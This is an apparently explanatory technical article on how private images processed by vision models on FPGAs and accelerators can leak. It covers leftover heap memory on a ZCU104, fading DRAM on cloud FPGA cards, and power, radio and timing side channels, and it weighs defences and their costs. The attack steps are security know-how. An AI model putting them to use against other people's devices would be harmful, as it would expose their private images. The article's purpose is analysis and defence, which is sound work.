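The 5s fill the fourth to ninth places, so the victim's picture must be 3 8 8 3 9 8. The attacker doesn't need to understand the other numbers.

In the real test, the heap was about 23 megabytes. A 224 × 224 colour picture takes up 0.15 megabytes at one byte per value, less than 1% of the heap. Madabhushi and colleagues found where the picture sat in the heap by running the model on their own picture with a constant, easily spotted value. They could practise on the victim's exact model because it came from Xilinx's public library.

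With leftover memory M and a picture that starts at a known position p, each pixel value is simply

x_i = M_{p+i}.

The attacker reads the image directly from memory instead of estimating it, as feature inversion does, and so needs no decoder, auxiliary data or image prior. Splitting the network at a deeper layer or hiding its small scores doesn't help, because those defences only change what the model computes from the image. Unusual images are as easy to recover as typical ones, unlike in attacks that rely on a face generator.

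The memory layout may be less stable than the paper suggests. Madabhushi and colleagues say the position stays the same for any image given to this model, but the pictures they describe were altered versions of one example, which presumably had the same dimensions. A program that decodes a whole photograph before shrinking it needs more memory for a larger photograph, which could shift whatever is stored after it. The paper doesn't specify whether the recovered copy was the decoded original or the reduced version that ResNet-50 takes. This matters for privacy because a 12-megapixel original has about 240 times as many pixels as the reduced version.

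### What a white picture can prove

In the main test, the team replaced pixels in Xilinx's example picture with pure white, then searched the leftover memory for a long run of the matching value and found one. Memory can contain that value for other reasons, but a coincidence is very unlikely because the team also found the different constant used in the practice run.

A constant value helps locate the picture but can't show whether it is recoverable, because a white area would look the same if the pixels came back in the wrong order or with red and blue swapped. The printed results show that pixel data remained in memory after the program ended, but not that anyone turned it back into a recognisable photograph.

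The paper reports that the team reconstructed the victim's picture using the position learned in the practice run, but it doesn't show a recovered photograph, give the number of pictures tried, or compare any recovered picture with its original. A comparison would have been simple, since every number in an intact copy should match the original.

The claim is still believable, because Zhou and colleagues recovered complete photographs from graphics cards in 2017 without knowing the images' width or position, and here the attacker knows both. But the attack could succeed anywhere from occasionally to nearly always, depending on how often other data overwrite the picture. The attacker in this test started reading once ResNet-50 had closed, and on a busy board the picture might not last long.

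The paper gives results for only one model. The team repeated the attack on a similar board, the ZCU102, but doesn't report those results separately.

### An attacker with the vendor's debugger

The attacker's privileges are probably the most serious limitation. Madabhushi and colleagues describe the attacker as a second user with Xilinx's debugger, which gives unrestricted access to other users' memory maps, but their screenshots show a command prompt that Linux normally gives an administrator. An administrator can usually access other users' data on any Linux computer, so if the attacker's account had those rights, the experiment provides little evidence of what an ordinary user could do.

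The team argues that the manufacturer has to provide a debugger because customers need to find faults in their programs. This debugger can reach the board's memory without the host's operating system checking each access, so the manufacturer is responsible for limiting what it can read. That seems right for a board that several people share, such as one in a university laboratory. It is less relevant to a smart camera with a single owner, since nobody else should have a login.

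An intruder who gained this much access to a camera could read each picture while the model was analysing it, so they would have little need for leftover memory. Leftover data would be useful mainly for recovering pictures from before the intruder arrived, but the published method couldn't locate those in the same way, because it needs the memory map of a program that is still running.

Madabhushi and colleagues told AMD about the attack on 14 July 2023, and the company acknowledged that it was valid on 23 August. AMD's acknowledgment is good evidence that the leak is real, but it doesn't show how well the attack recovers photographs or whether an ordinary account is enough to carry it out.

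### Protection that ends when the program does

Chips in this family also have hardware *memory protection units*, which can block one part of the chip from reading memory reserved for another. *Resurrection Attack* (Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these units protect data after a program has ended.

The experiment used the ZCU102 board, with one of its processors as the victim and another as the attacker. While the victim's program was active, the protection unit blocked the attacker from reading the program's memory and raised an error. After the program ended, the attacker could read the victim's data, both when the protection was off and when the attacker's own program had taken over the protected region.

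The unit had blocked everything it was set to block, but it doesn't erase memory, so the old data became readable as soon as the permissions changed. Customers who switch the unit on therefore can't rely on it to protect data left behind by finished work.

The victim's program wrote marker values instead of pictures, and the team controlled the protection settings throughout. The paper's scope did not include reconstructing a victim's data automatically. Unlike the ZCU104 test, though, this experiment covers the case where a new user receives memory that still holds the previous user's data. *Resurrection Attack* suggests that Xilinx chose not to erase the memory because doing so would slow down closing programs and reconfiguring the board.

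### Restricting the debugger

The simplest way to block the ZCU104 attack is to let each user debug only their own programs. The attacker could then not see ResNet-50's memory map or read its pages. Developers would lose little, since they rarely need to inspect another user's program.

Hiding the maps alone would help less, because an attacker who could still read the board's memory chips directly might search all of them for something that looks like a picture, without knowing which program left it there.

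Software permissions are also not enough if someone can reach the board's debugging port. *When FPGAs Meet the Cloud*, Electronics For You's announcement of a webinar by Madabhushi, now at AMD, summarises later experiments with such ports. Code loaded through a port could read the memory of a running virtual machine and of the *hypervisor*, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. It kept reading after the operating system crashed.

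Erasing memory when a program closes wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can read the data while the program is running. A camera manufacturer can disable the port before selling the device, but that is a harder choice for a company that rents out FPGA boards for development, because its customers may need the port for their own work.

### AMD's current guidance

AMD doesn't seem to have published a notice about the ZCU104 finding. *Security is a Priority*, AMD's list of its security notices, has no title matching the attack in a version that runs to June 2026, though a notice with a vaguer title might cover it. The list includes "briefs" about outside research, some of it on problems that AMD believes don't affect its products, so AMD could have included this finding without admitting a fault. If there is no notice, AMD may regard the problem as a matter of how customers set up their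 boards.

The closest advice is in AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*, published in July 2025 and updated in January 2026. It covers a different flaw in the same family of chips. When a processor requested an operation on a region of memory, the chip's management firmware didn't check whether the processor was allowed to use that memory.

AMD tells customers to limit access with the memory protection units, and warns that these are off until the customer configures them. The 2025.2 release of its tools adds a check on memory ranges to the firmware, but customers have to switch that on too and define the permitted ranges. In November 2025 AMD published another notice about firmware on these chips, *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware*.

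Xilinx Wiki's *Zynq UltraScale+ Isolation Configuration* offers customers example designs that use the protection units to divide the chip into separate parts. In some, the main processor runs PetaLinux while a second processor runs its own program. This separation is useful if that program handles the private images or comes from a supplier the customer doesn't trust.

A hardware unit that separates parts of the chip probably wouldn't have stopped the ZCU104 attack, because both users worked through the same PetaLinux system on the same processor and the unit would have had no obvious way to distinguish them. The protection has to come from PetaLinux and the debugger. AMD's notice about the firmware flaw doesn't cover the debugger or erasing memory after use.

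### Randomising where the picture is

Many operating systems use *address space layout randomisation*, which starts a program's heap at a different address on each run. This makes some attacks harder, but someone who can read the memory map can still find the picture. The map shows where the heap starts, and the distance from there to the picture doesn't change between runs.

A more effective version would rearrange the data inside the heap, for example by leaving gaps of random size between items. The attacker could then no longer learn from a practice run where the victim's picture was, and would have to search the whole heap. But 23 megabytes is not much to search, and the 2017 attack found photographs by looking for rows of similar pixels. Randomisation would also make it less certain which numbers belonged to the picture. It would be most useful if something else, such as the victim's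 next program, was likely to overwrite the picture before the attacker found it.

Randomisation can also make memory harder to erase. When each user's pages are scattered among those of other users, the system can't wipe one large block without destroying data that someone still needs, so it has to track every page. Electronics For You describes a tool called SCRUM that does this and worked in tests with randomisation switched on.

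### Why hiding a model's weights is different

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) randomises the layout of a language model's weights in GPU memory to stop thieves from copying them. In its scenario, the thief can read the GPU's raw memory from outside the system that runs the model, but can't see the memory maps. Without a defence, the thief hardly needs the maps, because serving software stores the weights in long continuous stretches, in a predictable order.

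CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and moves their pages to random places in the GPU's memory. It also sends harmless extra traffic over the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer to slow copying. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges stored in contiguous physical memory from 91% to 2%.

Jain and colleagues then tried to put copied weights back in order by testing different arrangements until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of weights without CloakLM, but couldn't reconstruct 64 megabytes with it. Shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on how fast the model answered.

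The pages in these tests were 2 megabytes each, so 64 megabytes filled only 32 pages. But 32 pages have 32! possible orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, far too many for an attacker who has to test complete arrangements. This is why even such a small model was already out of reach. An attacker might still find ways to recognise which pages belong together, and Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get round the defence.

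This reasoning mostly doesn't extend to input images, because an image is much smaller. ResNet-50's input takes 0.6 megabytes at full precision, so it usually fits inside a single 2-megabyte page. Shuffling the pages would move the image but leave it in one piece. Even a 12-megapixel photograph, stored at one byte per value, would fill only about 18 pages, with roughly 175 complete rows of pixels in each.

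Those strips would also be much easier to put in order than a model's weights. Neighbouring rows of a photograph look alike, so an attacker can check whether two strips fit together without arranging the other 16. That leaves 306 possible joins to compare, instead of about 6 × 10¹⁵ complete orders of the 18 pages. The attacker may not need to put every strip in order, since one strip could show a face, while a small part of a language model is of little use by itself.

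Slowing down the copying doesn't help much either. With CloakLM's extra traffic, copying 48 gigabytes took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. At that speed, copying ResNet-50's input would still take only a few thousandths of a second.

Weights are also used for longer than any one picture. They can remain in a GPU's memory for months, so shuffling them once, or every thousand or so steps, adds little work. Each picture arrives in a new request, so the software would have to choose a new place for it every time. That is possible, but erasing the picture once the model had finished with it would be simpler.

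CloakLM wasn't designed for the ZCU104 case. Jain and colleagues rule out attackers who can read memory maps, and they treat leftover data as a separate problem. Their standard of success is also specific to weights: stealing a model should cost more than training an equivalent one, which deters a competitor. Someone who wants a particular private photograph can't get an equivalent another way, so they may put far more effort into recovering it than the photographer put into taking it.

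## An image recovered from a cloud FPGA after its user logged out

The attacker on the ZCU104 board had to be logged in, with a debugger, while the victim's program was running. Zhehang Zhang, Madabhushi and two co-authors describe an attack without that requirement in *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (August 2024). They put a photograph in the memory of a cloud FPGA card and logged out. The card's next user could still read enough of the photograph to see what it showed.

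The FPGA card was part of the Open Cloud Testbed, which universities in Massachusetts run for research. On average, a new user could log in 17 minutes and 24 seconds after the previous one left. Nobody erased the memory in between, but some of the data decayed, so the recovered image was damaged.

Zhang and colleagues stored the photograph directly, without running a vision model. Their experiment shows what happens to data left on this kind of card, regardless of which program put it there.

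### Why the data fade slowly

The card's main memory is DRAM, the type that ordinary computers use. It stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit called a memory controller has to *refresh* the chips by reading every row of cells and writing it back at full strength, typically every 64 milliseconds. A row that isn't refreshed for 18 minutes misses about 17,000 of these rewrites.

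In most computers, the memory controller is a permanent part of the processor. On an FPGA card, it is often one of the circuits that users load, so removing a user's circuits also stops the refreshing. The data in memory then fades until the next user loads a new controller, which refreshes whatever is left. This is probably what happened on the testbed.

In a simple model, the voltage of a charged cell after time t is

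V(t) = V₀ e^(−t/τ),

and the chip reads the cell as charged while V(t) is above half of V₀. The cell therefore changes its value at t = τ ln 2. The constant τ differs from cell to cell because of tiny differences in manufacturing. Refreshing has to be frequent enough for the leakiest cells, but most cells would last much longer without it. A picture in unrefreshed memory loses a scattering of bits at first, then more and more. Heat speeds up the leak.

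Cells that start out empty don't change as the memory fades. If half the cells start out empty, even a completely faded memory will match the original in about half of its bits. A 50% match can therefore mean that nothing useful remains.

### Few intact words but many intact bits

By 18 minutes, less than 1% of the memory's 32-bit words still had their original values, but the photograph was not gone, because about 86% of the individual bits were still correct.

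The two figures fit together because a single wrong bit spoils a whole word. If bits fade independently, the chance that all 32 are right is 0.86³², or about 0.8%. The same calculation gives very different results for other kinds of data:

| Item | Bits | Chance that every bit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 1 | 86% |
| One colour value of a pixel | 8 | 30% |
| Memory word | 32 | 0.8% |
| Encryption key | 128 | About 1 in 240 million |

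The measurements also suggest that the errors were spread fairly evenly. If they had been concentrated in a few badly faded areas, most words elsewhere would have been intact.

### Why the photograph was still recognisable

The photograph measured 3,344 × 5,016 pixels. At this stage one bit in seven was wrong, but the picture was still recognisable, with a purple tint. It must have been in memory as uncompressed pixels, because a compressed file such as a JPEG would almost certainly be unreadable with that many errors. Decoding each part of a compressed picture depends on the data before it.

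An error in plain pixels affects only one colour of one pixel, and its size depends on which bit is wrong. For example, a brightness of 200 is 11001000 in binary. Changing the last bit gives 201, a difference nobody would notice, but changing the first gives 72, which appears as a conspicuous dark speck.

Suppose each of the eight bits is wrong with probability p = 0.14, whatever its original value. A pixel with true brightness v then comes out, on average, as

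(1 − 2p)v + 255p ≈ 0.72v + 36.

Black becomes dark grey and white becomes light grey, but lighter areas stay lighter than darker ones. Individual pixels vary around this average with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷)) ≈ 51,

which is very noisy on a scale from 0 to 255. But averaging over a 10 × 10 block of pixels cuts the noise to about 5, and a 16.8-megapixel photograph reduced in this way still has about 334 × 502 pixels. Something similar happens when a person views the whole picture on an ordinary screen, which has far fewer pixels than the photograph.

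This calculation treats the three colours alike, so it can't explain the tint. The image looks purple because green had become too dark compared with red and blue. An empty cell represents 0 in some parts of a memory chip and 1 in others, so perhaps more of the green values lay in cells that fade towards 0.

The input to a vision model would probably be harder to recognise, mainly because it is smaller. Averaging a 224 × 224 image over 4 × 4 blocks would reduce the noise to about 13 but leave only 56 × 56 pixels. At that size, a face that filled the frame might be recognisable, but a page of text would be unreadable.

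The number format matters too. FPGA software often stores a model's input as 8-bit whole numbers, which would fade much as the photograph did. A 32-bit floating-point number is more fragile because nine of its bits set its sign and approximate size. All nine would be right only about 26% of the time, and an error in one of them can make the value thousands of times too large. But a server may also hold a decoded copy of the full photograph, which would fade like the one in the experiment.

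These estimates apply only to a delay of about 18 minutes. If a service reassigned a card within a minute or two, the next customer could presumably recover a much clearer image. Electronics For You reports that the researchers recovered leftover data from a public testbed about 20 minutes after logout, so adding a few minutes' delay would not be a dependable defence.

### Getting the same card

The attacker in this experiment is the card's next user. They need no model weights and don't have to be present while the victim is working, but they must get the same physical card before the data fade.

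That is harder in a large commercial cloud, where a new customer could receive any of many cards. According to *PhasePrint* (2025), cloud companies deliberately make it difficult for customers to tell which FPGA they are using. The paper shows how to identify individual FPGAs by provoking timing errors that differ from chip to chip. But an attacker who can recognise a card still can't choose to receive it. They would have to keep renting cards until the right one came up, and might be too late by then. The leak therefore seems better suited to collecting whatever strangers leave behind than to finding a particular person's picture.

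### Clearing a card between users

When only one person uses a card at a time, the provider can overwrite all of its memory before the next person logs in. Zhang and colleagues say Amazon's F1 service, which rented out FPGAs, did this. They found that popular software for running programs on FPGAs doesn't clear the memory automatically, and neither do most proposed systems for sharing FPGAs in a cloud.

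Amazon's cloud division, AWS, set 20 December 2025 as the retirement date for F1 and now offers F2. The praise for F1 doesn't show how F2 handles old data, but F2's specifications allow an estimate of how long clearing its memory would take. Each FPGA has 16 GiB of high-bandwidth memory and 64 GiB of ordinary DRAM, according to AWS. Clearing the high-bandwidth memory would take about 0.03 seconds at the advertised peak of 460 GiB per second. Clearing the ordinary DRAM would take about a minute even at 1 GiB per second, which is slow for this kind of memory. The testbed took more than 17 minutes to hand over a card, so an extra minute would add little to the wait.

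Clearing memory promptly is a much older idea than cloud FPGAs. In *Shredding Your Garbage* (2005), Chow, Pfaff and colleagues complained that common software left passwords and confidential documents in memory indefinitely. They proposed overwriting data with zeros when a program frees its memory, or within a short, predictable time afterwards. They built this into the parts of the system that manage memory, so individual programs didn't have to do it, and found the slowdown negligible.

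Some systems now clear memory twice. Ghaf's *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown* describes a platform that wipes a virtual machine's memory at shutdown and zeros it again before anything else uses it. The early wipe shortens how long old data are exposed, and the later one clears anything the first missed, but writing everything twice takes longer.

Switching off the power may not erase everything immediately. Electronics For You says that a power cycle clears memory but takes the whole device offline. However, DRAM also loses data gradually when it has no power, and *cold boot attacks* exploit what remains. Since most bits on the testbed survived 18 minutes without erasure, I would not rely on switching a card off and straight back on.

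### Clearing a card that others are still using

Cloud companies currently give each FPGA to one customer at a time, but researchers have proposed dividing one among several to make better use of it. The provider couldn't wipe a shared FPGA's whole memory when one customer left, because the others would still have data there, and turning off the power would interrupt their work.

In their paper on the ZCU104, Madabhushi and colleagues discuss two special memory hardware designs that could make clearing faster. *RowClone* keeps a row of zeros inside the memory chip and copies it over other rows, so the processor doesn't have to send billions of zeros. *RowReset* changes the voltages supplied to the memory so that the cells lose their old values.

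Both designs work best on long, unbroken stretches of memory, so Madabhushi and colleagues consider them risky on a shared FPGA, where different users' pages may be mixed together. Even a single row of DRAM can contain pages from two users, because a row often holds 8 kilobytes, twice the usual page size. The designs may also need a modified memory controller, which a provider can't add to cards it already owns.

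SCRUM (Secure Cleanup of Residual User Memory), the page-tracking tool from the previous section, uses software instead. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and erases only the departing user's pages.

According to Electronics For You, SCRUM cleared up to 3 GB in under eight seconds in the worst case tested, while other processor cores were competing for the memory. It used only one core, leaving the others free for active users. That is at least about 375 MB per second. At that speed, clearing all 80 GiB attached to one of Amazon's F2 FPGAs would take nearly four minutes, although a shared system would need to clear only the departing user's part.

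These figures come from a webinar announcement, which doesn't specify which board the researchers used or how much SCRUM slowed the other users' programs. According to the announcement, software clearing can leave a gap between the end of a program and the end of the clean-up. The gap matters mainly if someone can read memory before the system reassigns it, as the attacker on the ZCU104 did.

*Funky* (2025), a system for sharing FPGAs in a cloud, uses a monitoring program that prevents each application from reaching another's memory and writes zeros over an application's FPGA memory when the application finishes. Funky can also pause an application and save its state, including some of the data from the FPGA, to resume it later. If the saved state included a private image, the provider would have to delete that copy as well as clear the card.

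### Data outside the main memory

An FPGA also has small memories inside the chip, called *Block RAM*, which the operating system doesn't always track. A tool that erases a list of the user's pages may therefore miss data left there. Unlike DRAM, Block RAM keeps its contents without refreshing while the chip has power.

Electronics For You describes an experiment in which a program left an encryption key in Block RAM. The program had expanded the 128-bit key into 176 bytes of related values, as AES encryption requires. After it ended, an unrelated program read all 176 bytes, enough to reconstruct the key. The researchers repeated the attack on an Intel Cyclone V, so the problem isn't limited to AMD's chips. Block RAM can also hold a model's weights and features, but this experiment did not try to recover an image.

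Clearing an FPGA can't remove every physical trace of a user's data either. UC San Diego's *FPGA Pentimenti* describes how holding a value in an FPGA slightly changes the speed of its transistors. A later user can measure the change and work out some of the earlier user's data. The change builds up while a circuit holds the same value for a long time, so it is a more plausible threat to a fixed key than to a photograph that a vision model processes in a fraction of a second.

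## Recovering images from an accelerator's power consumption

Clearing memory can't stop an attacker who measures a chip's power consumption while the chip processes an image, because the attacker infers the pixels from changes in power use and never reads the memory. This is a *side-channel attack*, which exploits a by-product of computing such as power use, radio emissions or running time.

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered handwritten digits from the power consumption of an FPGA running a small vision network. In October 2026, researchers reported rough colour reconstructions of ordinary photographs, though under conditions that made the attack much easier.

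### Why power use depends on the data

A digital chip uses much of its power when bits change. Switching a bit from 0 to 1 or back charges or discharges a tiny part of the circuit. As a rough model, the energy used in one clock cycle (the chip's basic time step) is

E = E₀ + ch,

where E₀ is the energy the chip uses whatever the data, h is the number of bits that change, and c is the energy per change. Suppose part of a circuit holds one pixel at a time, as an 8-bit number:

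| Old and new pixel | In binary | Bits that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 00000000, then 00000000 | 0 |
| 0, then 255 | 00000000, then 11111111 | 8 |
| 128, then 129 | 10000000, then 10000001 | 1 |
| 127, then 128 | 01111111, then 10000000 | 8 |

Processing a plain background therefore uses little power, and processing a sharp edge uses a lot. But power is an imperfect guide to differences in brightness, because changing a pixel value from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits even though nobody could see the difference.

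The measurement also gives only the chip's total power consumption. If the chip processes thousands of pixels at once, their effects blend together. The attack works best when the power at each moment depends on only a few pixels.

### A buffer that exposes a few pixels at a time

The FPGA in the 2018 experiment had this weakness because it used a *line buffer*, a common circuit that holds the latest few rows of an image. In each clock cycle, one new pixel enters the buffer and the first layer's filter moves one place along the row. With a 3 × 3 filter, the power used in that cycle depends mainly on the nine pixels now under the filter and the three it has just left. Wei and his co-authors estimated that the convolution circuit accounted for over 80% of the power used by this part of the chip.

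The chip was a Xilinx Spartan-6 on a board designed for research on power attacks. It ran a four-layer network whose weights were all 1 or −1. The attacker knew the image size and the network's structure but not its weights, and needed access to the board. The paper's examples of possible attackers are an insider at the company hosting the model and someone on the accelerator's design team.

The simpler of two attacks uses only the power measured while the chip processes the private image. Low power means the pixels under the filter are alike, so the attack marks them as background. The remaining pixels form a silhouette. The team tested this on 500 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. A separate classifier recognised the digit in 81.6% of the silhouettes when the network used 3 × 3 filters, and in 64.6% with 5 × 5 filters. Larger filters make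 the silhouettes thicker, so a 1 may look like an 8.

With the smaller filters, the attack correctly labelled 86% of pixels as background or digit. But about 81% of MNIST pixels are pure black, so labelling every pixel as background would do almost as well. The recognition rate is therefore better evidence of the attack's success.

The stronger attack assumes that the attacker could run known images on the same device beforehand. It records which groups of pixels go with which power readings, then finds the groups that best fit the private image's readings. Neighbouring groups overlap, so the attack chooses groups that match on the pixels they share. The attack used readings from 300 images of digits to reconstruct 200 others, and the classifier recognised 89.8% of the reconstructions. Without the overlap check, the classifier recognised 15%, although the average pixel error rose only from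 1.65 to 2.98 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Digits on a black background are easy to recover. Wei and colleagues also tried to recover a mammogram of 168 × 84 pixels, using the power readings from the digits. They recovered the outline of the breast and some of its shading. They argue that the attack could reveal which part of the body a scan shows, but one blurry example doesn't establish that it could reveal a diagnosis.

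### Measuring power from inside a shared chip

An attacker who rents part of a shared FPGA can monitor its power consumption without touching the board. All the circuits on the chip share a power supply, so when one draws more power, the voltage dips slightly and the others run a little slower. The attacker's circuit can detect the dip by timing its own signals. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that used such a sensor to reconstruct images from a network with two-valued weights. As in the 2018 attack, the background and the object had distinct power patterns.

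Power2Picture (Huegle et al., 2023) added a generative network that turned the sensor's readings into pictures. Like a decoder trained on a classifier's scores, the network can fill in detail that the readings don't contain. The images were again 28 × 28 pixel greyscale pictures of digits or clothing.

Generative networks have also helped recover images from other kinds of chip. *PowerGAN* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied accelerators that do arithmetic inside the memory, using analogue signals. *Leaking at the Edge* reports reconstructing images from the radio emissions of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks. This result matters because the Coral is a commercial product, and Wei and colleagues had said their own method wouldn't work directly on TPUs. But the attacker has to be close to the device, as in the 2018 attack.

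### Colour photographs in October 2026

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) moved from small greyscale images to colour photographs from ImageNet. The victim's circuit processed the photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, the input size ResNet-50 uses, while a sensor elsewhere on the same FPGA recorded the voltage.

What the attacker could recover depended on how the circuit handled colour. If it processed red, green and blue together, the readings gave a grey image, which the team coloured with existing software. If it processed them one after another, the attacker could measure each colour separately. These are the average scores for five photographs, after enlarging the results to the photographs' original sizes:

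| Image | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shrunk to the attack's resolution and enlarged again | 28.25 | 0.781 |
| Colours measured separately | 14.77 | 0.426 |
| Grey image | 14.25 | 0.417 |
| Grey image with colour added by software | 14.21 | 0.417 |

The first row shows the best result any attack could achieve at this resolution. The real reconstructions were much worse, with a typical error of nearly a fifth of the full brightness range. Colouring them with software did not improve the scores, so the colours were essentially guesses. The photograph with the lowest PSNR, about 9 decibels, also had the highest SSIM, about 0.6, so the attack may have recovered its shapes but got the brightness badly wrong.

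Even these results are optimistic, because they assume that power rises with brightness. The readings follow the number of 1s in each pixel's binary value, which can take only nine values, from 0 to 8. Pixels of almost the same brightness can differ widely in this number. For example, 127 has seven 1s, while 128 has one.

Etim and colleagues therefore also tried to identify a photograph's subject from the counts of 1s. They converted ImageNet photographs to these counts in software and trained five kinds of classifier on them. The classifiers chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of 50,000 new photographs, so perfectly measured counts would often reveal the subject.

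With real power readings, the classifiers did much worse. The team tested nine photographs on seven trained models, including two versions each of two designs. The models gave 16 correct answers out of 42 on the six high-contrast photographs and none on the three low-contrast ones. Each high-contrast photograph was recognised by at least one model, but an attacker wouldn't know which model's answer was correct.

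### Practical obstacles

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published attacks in *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* and explained that recovering inputs is hard in practice because the attacker gets only one set of readings for each private image. A camera almost never takes exactly the same picture twice, so the attacker can't average out the noise as someone stealing an encryption key can by measuring the same key thousands of times.

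To recover exact pixels, the attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the model or practice on the same device. If the attacker has to steal the weights first, any errors in the weights carry over to the image. Most attacks also assume that the attacker can get close to the hardware and that the hardware has no defences.

The attack in the October 2026 study no longer requires the attacker to be near the device. The victim still had to process the same photograph twice, because the recorder could hold only half an image. The attacker must also know the network and how the circuit implements it.

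That last assumption is hard to meet. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, built the same network in four ways on one model of board. An attack trained on one version's emissions identified an image's class about 35% to 40% of the time on that version. On the other versions, it usually did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

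Etim and colleagues also made the attack easier by having the victim's circuit run a single filter of the first layer, with nothing else active on the FPGA except the sensor. They slowed the circuit to 25 MHz (such accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz) and made its power vary more with the pixels. Each photograph took about 33 minutes to record, mostly because of a slow data connection. Cloud companies don't yet divide an FPGA between customers, so an ordinary customer couldn't carry out this attack on Amazon's service.

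An attacker may not need to recover the whole image. Horváth and colleagues tested a commercial Xilinx accelerator on a ZCU104, the board also used in the leftover-memory experiment. They trained a classifier on the accelerator's radio emissions, without using the network's structure or weights, and it identified which handwritten digit was being processed 88.6% of the time. For a medical model, the equivalent might be learning that a scan shows a tumour. But the attacker needs labelled readings to train the classifier, and ten neat digits are much easier to tell apart than real diagnoses.

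### What running time and cache use reveal

Software that can't measure power may still be able to measure how long a model takes to run. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied vision-language models running on a person's own computer. The attacker is a malicious program running under the same user account, without administrator rights.

Some of these models split an image into a grid of tiles that suits its shape, then add a small version of the whole image. A grid with m rows and n columns gives mn + 1 pieces to process. In the tests, a tall or wide image gave three pieces and took about 48 seconds on an Intel processor, while a square one gave five and took about 110 seconds. The times for the two groups never overlapped, so the processing time was always enough to tell them apart. LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to the same square, took about the same time for all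 of them.

The attacker also counted *cache misses*, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower main memory. Dense images such as X-rays caused slightly more misses than pages of text did. Using both timing and cache misses, a simple classifier sorted images into four categories with 84% accuracy. Two categories were tall and two were square, so timing alone would have given about 50% accuracy.

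The images were synthetic, with each category limited to one shape, and real pictures would probably be harder to sort. The cache signal also disappeared on an AMD processor with a larger cache, although the timing difference remained. Neither measurement comes close to reconstructing a picture. They might show that someone at a clinic has opened an X-ray instead of a report, but not whose X-ray it is or what it shows. (Memory access patterns can give similar hints even when the memory is encrypted.)

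### Defences and their costs

*Masking* hides the pixels behind random numbers during the calculation. If x_i are the pixels under a filter with weights w_i, the chip adds a random number r_i to each pixel and corrects the result afterwards:

Σ w_i(x_i + r_i) − Σ w_i r_i = Σ w_i x_i.

The answer is unchanged, but the power consumption now depends on x_i + r_i, which looks random. Each pixel needs its own random number, because adding the same one everywhere would leave plain areas uniform and the silhouette visible. Wei and colleagues proposed this defence but didn't test it. The chip has to generate the random numbers and calculate the correction, which takes extra time and power. Steps such as setting negative numbers to zero need more complicated masking, because subtracting a correction doesn't give the right answer.

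*Shuffling* runs the calculations in a random order. Wei and colleagues suggest changing the order of the filters, which would disrupt the attack that compares readings from several of them. This would probably do little against the silhouette attack, which needs readings from only one filter. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues lists slower processing and higher power use as the drawbacks of shuffling.

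Adding random noise to the power supply is simpler but uses more energy, and Wei and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to filter out some of the noise. Noise should protect images better than it protects encryption keys, because the attacker can't average many readings of the same image. But averaging over small areas of the image could still reveal large shapes, as with the faded photograph from the cloud FPGA.

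Mohammadi and colleagues also describe *balanced logic*, which makes the same number of bits switch regardless of the data. This directly addresses the link between data and power consumption, but it needs a larger chip and slows it down. Metal shielding blocks radio emissions, but it can't stop a sensor inside the same FPGA from picking up changes in power.

Few studies measure what protection costs. Liu and colleagues did so for *folding*, which splits each layer's work into smaller pieces spread over more clock cycles. They ran a network that sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, and trained an attack to identify the class from the chip's emissions:

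| Folding | Attack's accuracy | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

High folding made the network 13 times slower, and the attack's accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing. High folding may not protect the pixels either. Etim and colleagues found that processing the colours one after another exposed more of the image, because the attacker could measure each colour separately.

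They also tested a defence that replaces every pixel with a nearby value whose binary form has a different number of 1s. It reduced the victim's accuracy much more than the attacker's. At the mildest setting, the victim's VGG-19 classifier fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while the attacker's VGG-19, tested in software, fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. The defence changed each pixel's brightness a lot but its count of 1s by only one. It also used the same rule for every image, so an attacker could retrain on altered pictures.

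Restricting who can take measurements avoids these losses. Giving each FPGA to a single customer keeps other customers' sensors off the chip, but leaves part of it idle. Some processors also report their power use to software. The 2025 survey describes an attack that used Intel's power readings to steal a model's weights. Limiting such readings to administrators would block ordinary programs from doing this, but developers also use the readings to find out why their software is slow.

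The same trade-off applies to the counters that report cache misses. Hadad and Guri recommend blocking ordinary programs from reading them, but this doesn't hide the running time. Making every image take as long as a square one would hide it, but would increase the time for a tall image from 49 to 111 seconds. Resizing every image to one fixed size is faster, but the model may then be unable to read small print.

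## Running vision models on encrypted memory or encrypted data

Most of the defences described so far rely on the company that runs the hardware to clear the memory, restrict the debugger or keep strangers off the chip. Two broader approaches also try to protect an image from that company. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. Cryptographic methods go further and let a server analyse an image without decrypting it.

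### Isolation, memory encryption and attestation

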